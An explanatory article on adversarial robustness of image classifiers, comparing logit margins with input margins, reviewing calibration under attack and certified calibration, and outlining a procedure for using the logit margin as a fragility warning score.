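Within one adversarially trained network, predictions with a larger logit margin are usually harder for an attack to change. The margin can be computed in a single pass through the network, so a small margin can serve as a quick warning that a prediction is fragile. The relation fails for some networks, though, and it doesn't hold for comparisons between networks, since adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than standard ones.

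### When the two margins rank inputs alike

Estimating an input margin takes an attack with many steps, which is too slow for a system that has to answer at once. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore asked when the logit margin M can stand in for the input margin R. They measure M from the predicted class, because a deployed system doesn't know the correct one. They define a network as margin-consistent if, for any two inputs,

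R(x1) ≤ R(x2) exactly when M(x1) ≤ M(x2)

They prove that a threshold on M can separate fragile inputs (those with R at most ε) from robust ones at every budget ε if and only if M ranks inputs in the same order as R. The values of M and R don't have to match.

To see that it is sufficient, set the threshold λ to the logit margin of the fragile input with the largest input margin. Every other fragile input has an equal or smaller input margin, so its logit margin is at most λ. Every robust input has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above λ.

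A threshold on the logit margin can flag exactly the fragile inputs at every perturbation budget only if inputs with smaller input margins also have smaller logit margins. Suppose one input has an input margin of 6/255 and a logit margin of 3, while another has an input margin of 10/255 and a logit margin of 2. At a budget of 8/255, only the first is fragile, but any threshold high enough to flag it also flags the second.

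An input's margin is roughly its logit margin divided by the slope, the rate at which the logit margin shrinks as the input moves toward the boundary. Ranking inputs by logit margin therefore matches ranking them by input margin when the slope is similar for all inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that this happens when the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. A bounded Lipschitz constant is not enough, because the slope can still vary below the bound, and an input with a small logit margin can be far from the boundary if its slope is also small.

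The logit margin is a safer score than the confidence. With two classes they rank inputs the same way, but with more classes the ranking by confidence can depend on the temperature. Suppose one input has a single competing class with a logit 1 below the top logit, and another has four competing classes with logits 2 below the top, with all other classes negligible. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.65 at temperature 1, but 0.88 and 0.93 at temperature 0.5. The second input has the larger logit margin at both temperatures.

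### Measurements on robust networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 robust networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. They used FAB to estimate the L-infinity input margins of all 10,000 test images and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 therefore means that the two margins order 87.5% of pairs the same way.

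For all but two networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. The table shows some of the results, with detection scores at a budget of 8/255. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen fragile image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the share of robust images that are wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

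| Training and dataset | Robust accuracy | τ | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 36.9% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 23% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.1% | 0.75 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Most consistent network, CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 0.82 | 0.98 | 13% |
| Adversarial training, stopped early, CIFAR-100 | 19.0% | 0.83 | 0.97 | 18% |
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | 41.4% | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| DyART, CIFAR-10 | 63.9% | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |

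A network's robust accuracy did not predict how well its logit margins ranked the images. The approach also worked on ImageNet, where τ ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 across five networks, and on ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for L2 robustness, where τ ranged from 0.66 to 0.80.

All these figures depend on FAB. If the attack overestimates the distance by more on images with large logit margins, the true correlation is weaker than the measured one. The agreement with AutoAttack doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the total share of robust images at one budget.

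Ngnawé and colleagues also used the score to estimate robust accuracy by attacking only a small random subset of images. They chose the threshold that best fitted this subset, then counted the correctly classified test images above it. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below 2 percentage points for most networks. But attacking 300 images and reporting the share still classified correctly would also give an average error of about 2 points, so the method saves little work.

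### The two exceptions

Both networks with a low τ were trained with methods that directly target the input margin, MMA (Ding et al.) and DyART (Xu et al.). At the threshold that caught 95% of the fragile images, the score also flagged 83% of the robust ones, so it is almost useless as a filter. Replacing the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space raised τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.45 for DyART.

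The cause is unclear. Both methods treat each image according to its own distance from the boundary, so the slope may vary more between images than after training with one fixed budget. But an MMA network trained for the L2 norm had a τ of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.96, so the method alone can't explain the failure. Measurement error may also have contributed, since MMA training can flatten the loss surface in a way that hampers attacks.

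As a substitute, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the input margin from the penultimate layer's features. They used FAB to estimate the margins of 5,000 training images and held out 1,000 of those images for validation. The learned score raised τ to 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for DyART, and cut false alarms from 83% to 51% and 33%, respectively. It was still less accurate than the plain logit margin was on the other networks. Because the small network learns from FAB's estimates, it will also reproduce any systematic errors in them.

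### Networks trained only on clean images

For a standard network, almost every input lies within 8/255 of the decision boundary, so hardly any predictions are robust. Suppose that a confidence threshold flags 95% of fragile inputs and 20% of robust ones. If half of 10,000 inputs are fragile, 4,250 pass unflagged, and only 6% of those are fragile. If 95% of the inputs are fragile, 875 pass, and 54% of those are fragile. An equally good ranking by confidence is therefore much less useful when the network has few robust predictions.

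Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that confidence can still be related to distance in a standard network. For one standard network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they sorted the test images into ten equal groups by the L2 length of the smallest perturbation that the Carlini-Wagner attack found. Both accuracy and average confidence rose with distance. However, these averages over large groups don't show how well confidence would rank individual images by distance.

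Average confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for the images closest to the boundary, although the most fragile group on ImageNet was relatively well calibrated. The most distant groups were almost perfectly calibrated. When Qin and colleagues trained the same network several times, its predictions were also less stable on the fragile images. Even without an attack, high confidence is therefore generally least reliable on the images that are easiest to attack.

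Qin and colleagues used this pattern to improve calibration. They divided the training images into groups by robustness and smoothed the labels of each group separately. If a group's average confidence on validation images exceeded its accuracy, they lowered the target probability of the correct class for that group:

new target = old target − a · (confidence − accuracy)

where a is a small step size. This calibrated the networks better than earlier forms of label smoothing, particularly on data that differed from the training set. The method resembles the smoothing by difficulty that Lee and colleagues added to adversarial training, but its purpose is calibration, not robustness.

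### Comparing confidence between networks

Between networks, the relation tends to reverse, with more confident networks being less robust. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with standard networks of the same architectures. The robust networks were generally less confident, and in particular had lower average confidence on their wrong predictions.

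Architecture also affects confidence. Two of the designs, one that normalises its features and weights and one that combines three networks, had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training. They were underconfident on correct predictions and had about the same confidence on wrong ones.

Lower confidence doesn't always mean better calibration. Grabinski and colleagues note that robust networks are not always better calibrated on clean data. They report an average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for standard networks and 0.19 for robust ones, but the figure for standard networks is implausible, because a network that is right on 90% of images and overconfident throughout has an expected calibration error of at most 0.10.

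*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite ranking. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the calibration error was 3.1% for a standard network and 20.7% for an adversarially trained one. Perturbing the images to raise the adversarially trained network's confidence without changing its predictions reduced its calibration error to 11.9%, which suggests that the network had been underconfident. Fitting a temperature could correct much of this underconfidence.

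### Confident wrong answers

An attacker can push an image far enough past the decision boundary that the network becomes confident in the wrong class. Kalita and Singh measured this on 14 standard CIFAR-10 networks by using low confidence to tell images attacked with PGD from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.37 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.02 at 8/255. At the larger budget, an attacked image therefore had higher confidence than a clean one about 98% of the time.

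In tests by Grabinski and colleagues, robust networks' confidence still separated correct predictions from wrong ones under PGD, while standard networks were often more confident when they were wrong. The two kinds of network did about equally well at this on clean images and under Square Attack. Grabinski and colleagues infer from the Square Attack result that adversarial training overfits to gradient attacks. But the standard networks kept higher accuracy than the robust ones under Square Attack, so the attack may have been too weak to test this.

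If margin consistency also held for attacked images, no attack within the budget ε could evade a correctly chosen threshold. The original image lies within ε of the attacked one and is classified differently, so the attacked image's input margin is at most ε and the score would flag it. An attacker therefore has to find images on which the ranking fails.

Ngnawé and colleagues measured the ranking on ordinary test images and left specially crafted ones to future work. They did check the adversarial examples that FAB produced, and almost all had logit margins far below the threshold. This is weak evidence, because FAB searches for the nearest point across the boundary, where the logit margin is close to zero by definition. An attack that maximises the wrong class's logit margin within the budget would be a much harder test.

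Checking whether a prediction stays the same under mild changes to the image gives some information beyond confidence when images are attacked. Kalita and Singh applied six such changes, including a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression, and combined the share of unchanged labels with the average change in confidence. On clean data, this consistency score was worse than confidence at finding wrong predictions. For convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, its average AUROC was 0.82, against 0.88 for confidence. It also took 8 to 15 times as long. Under PGD at 2/255, however, it distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83.

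An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but fewer attacks then change the prediction. Kalita and Singh added a term rewarding stable predictions to the attack objective. At 8/255, a moderate weight on this term lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67, and 86% of attacks still changed the prediction. A larger weight lowered the AUROC to 0.05, but only 9% of attacks did so. They did not test stronger attacks of this kind.

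Another kind of attack changes the confidence but not the prediction, so it cannot be detected from accuracy. On ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, Emde and colleagues used such attacks to raise a standard network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. The largest increase for an adversarially trained network was from 9.0% to 13.5%. An attacker could use this method to trigger false warnings in a system that sends uncertain cases to a person.

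### Guarantees about confidence

Certified calibration limits how far such attacks can distort the confidences of a whole test set. Emde and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. This gives each input a radius within which its prediction can't change and its confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They use these limits to bound the Brier score, here the mean squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct prediction or 0 for a wrong one. In the worst case, the attacker lowers the confidence of every correct prediction to l and raises that of every wrong one to u.

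Suppose a correct prediction has a confidence of 0.9 with limits of 0.7 and 0.97, and a wrong one has a confidence of 0.6 with limits of 0.4 and 0.8. The Brier score is (0.1² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.185 without an attack, and at most (0.3² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.365 with one. The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because a small change can move a prediction into another confidence bin. Emde and colleagues search for the worst case of this error numerically, so their result is an approximation rather than a strict guarantee.

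*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation and works on any differentiable classifier. Its bound on the miscalibration in each confidence bin is the sum of the miscalibration on clean data, an allowance for sampling error, and the largest gradient of the confidence in that bin times the perturbation size. At an L2 perturbation size of 0.1, the bounds held for 90% to 99% of bins on medical images like those used to compute them. But they were loose, often 0.3 to 0.6 away from the actual miscalibration, and they held less often on images from a different distribution.

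These bounds are not strict guarantees either, because they use only the gradient at the clean input. In the two-class example with the score multiplied by 10, the confidence at (1, 0.5) is almost 1 and its gradient is about 10⁻²⁰. The method would predict no noticeable change in confidence, but a perturbation of length 1 lowers it to 0.5.

Kalita and Singh offer a guarantee based on the logit margin of a single prediction, but only against their six mild changes. They apply the changes to a set of unlabelled images and record, for each image, √2 times the largest resulting shift in the logit vector. They certify a new image if its logit margin exceeds a threshold, which is the 951st smallest of these values for 1,000 images and an error rate of 5%. For images from the same distribution, the probability that an image is certified and one of the changes flips its prediction is at most 5%.

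The guarantee held in all 84 runs, with at most 0.3% of images certified and then flipped. It certified 23% of images on average, but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the worst perturbation.

### Using the logit margin as a warning score

A fragile prediction can be correct, and a robust one can be wrong, so a low logit margin is a reason for a closer check and not for rejecting the answer. The score is useful for deciding which inputs to send to a slower attack, a formal verifier or a person. These steps adapt the method of Ngnawé and colleagues:

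1. Choose the norm and the budget, and draw at least 500 images of the kind the system will see that were not used in training.
2. Estimate their input margins with a minimum-distance attack. Run AutoAttack at the chosen budget as well, and correct any margin that it shows to be too large.
3. Compare the rankings by input margin and logit margin, overall and for each class. Don't use the score if the correlation is weak or nearly all the images are fragile.
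4. On half of the images, find the logit margin below which 95% of the fragile ones fall, and use it as the threshold. Measure missed cases and false alarms on the other half.
5. Attack the score itself by maximising the logit margin of each wrong class within the budget, and count the wrong answers that end up above the threshold.

The threshold has limited precision. Checking it on 250 fragile images gives a detection rate with a sampling error of about 1.4 points.

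A developer who changes the loss needs to repeat the procedure. Ngnawé and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different robust training methods. At a budget of 8/255, the threshold needed to detect 95% of fragile images was 4.1 for TRADES, 8.4 for MART and 11.0 for plain adversarial training. A developer who switched from TRADES to plain adversarial training but kept the old threshold would miss many fragile predictions. If only the temperature changes, it is enough to divide the threshold by the same number as the logits.
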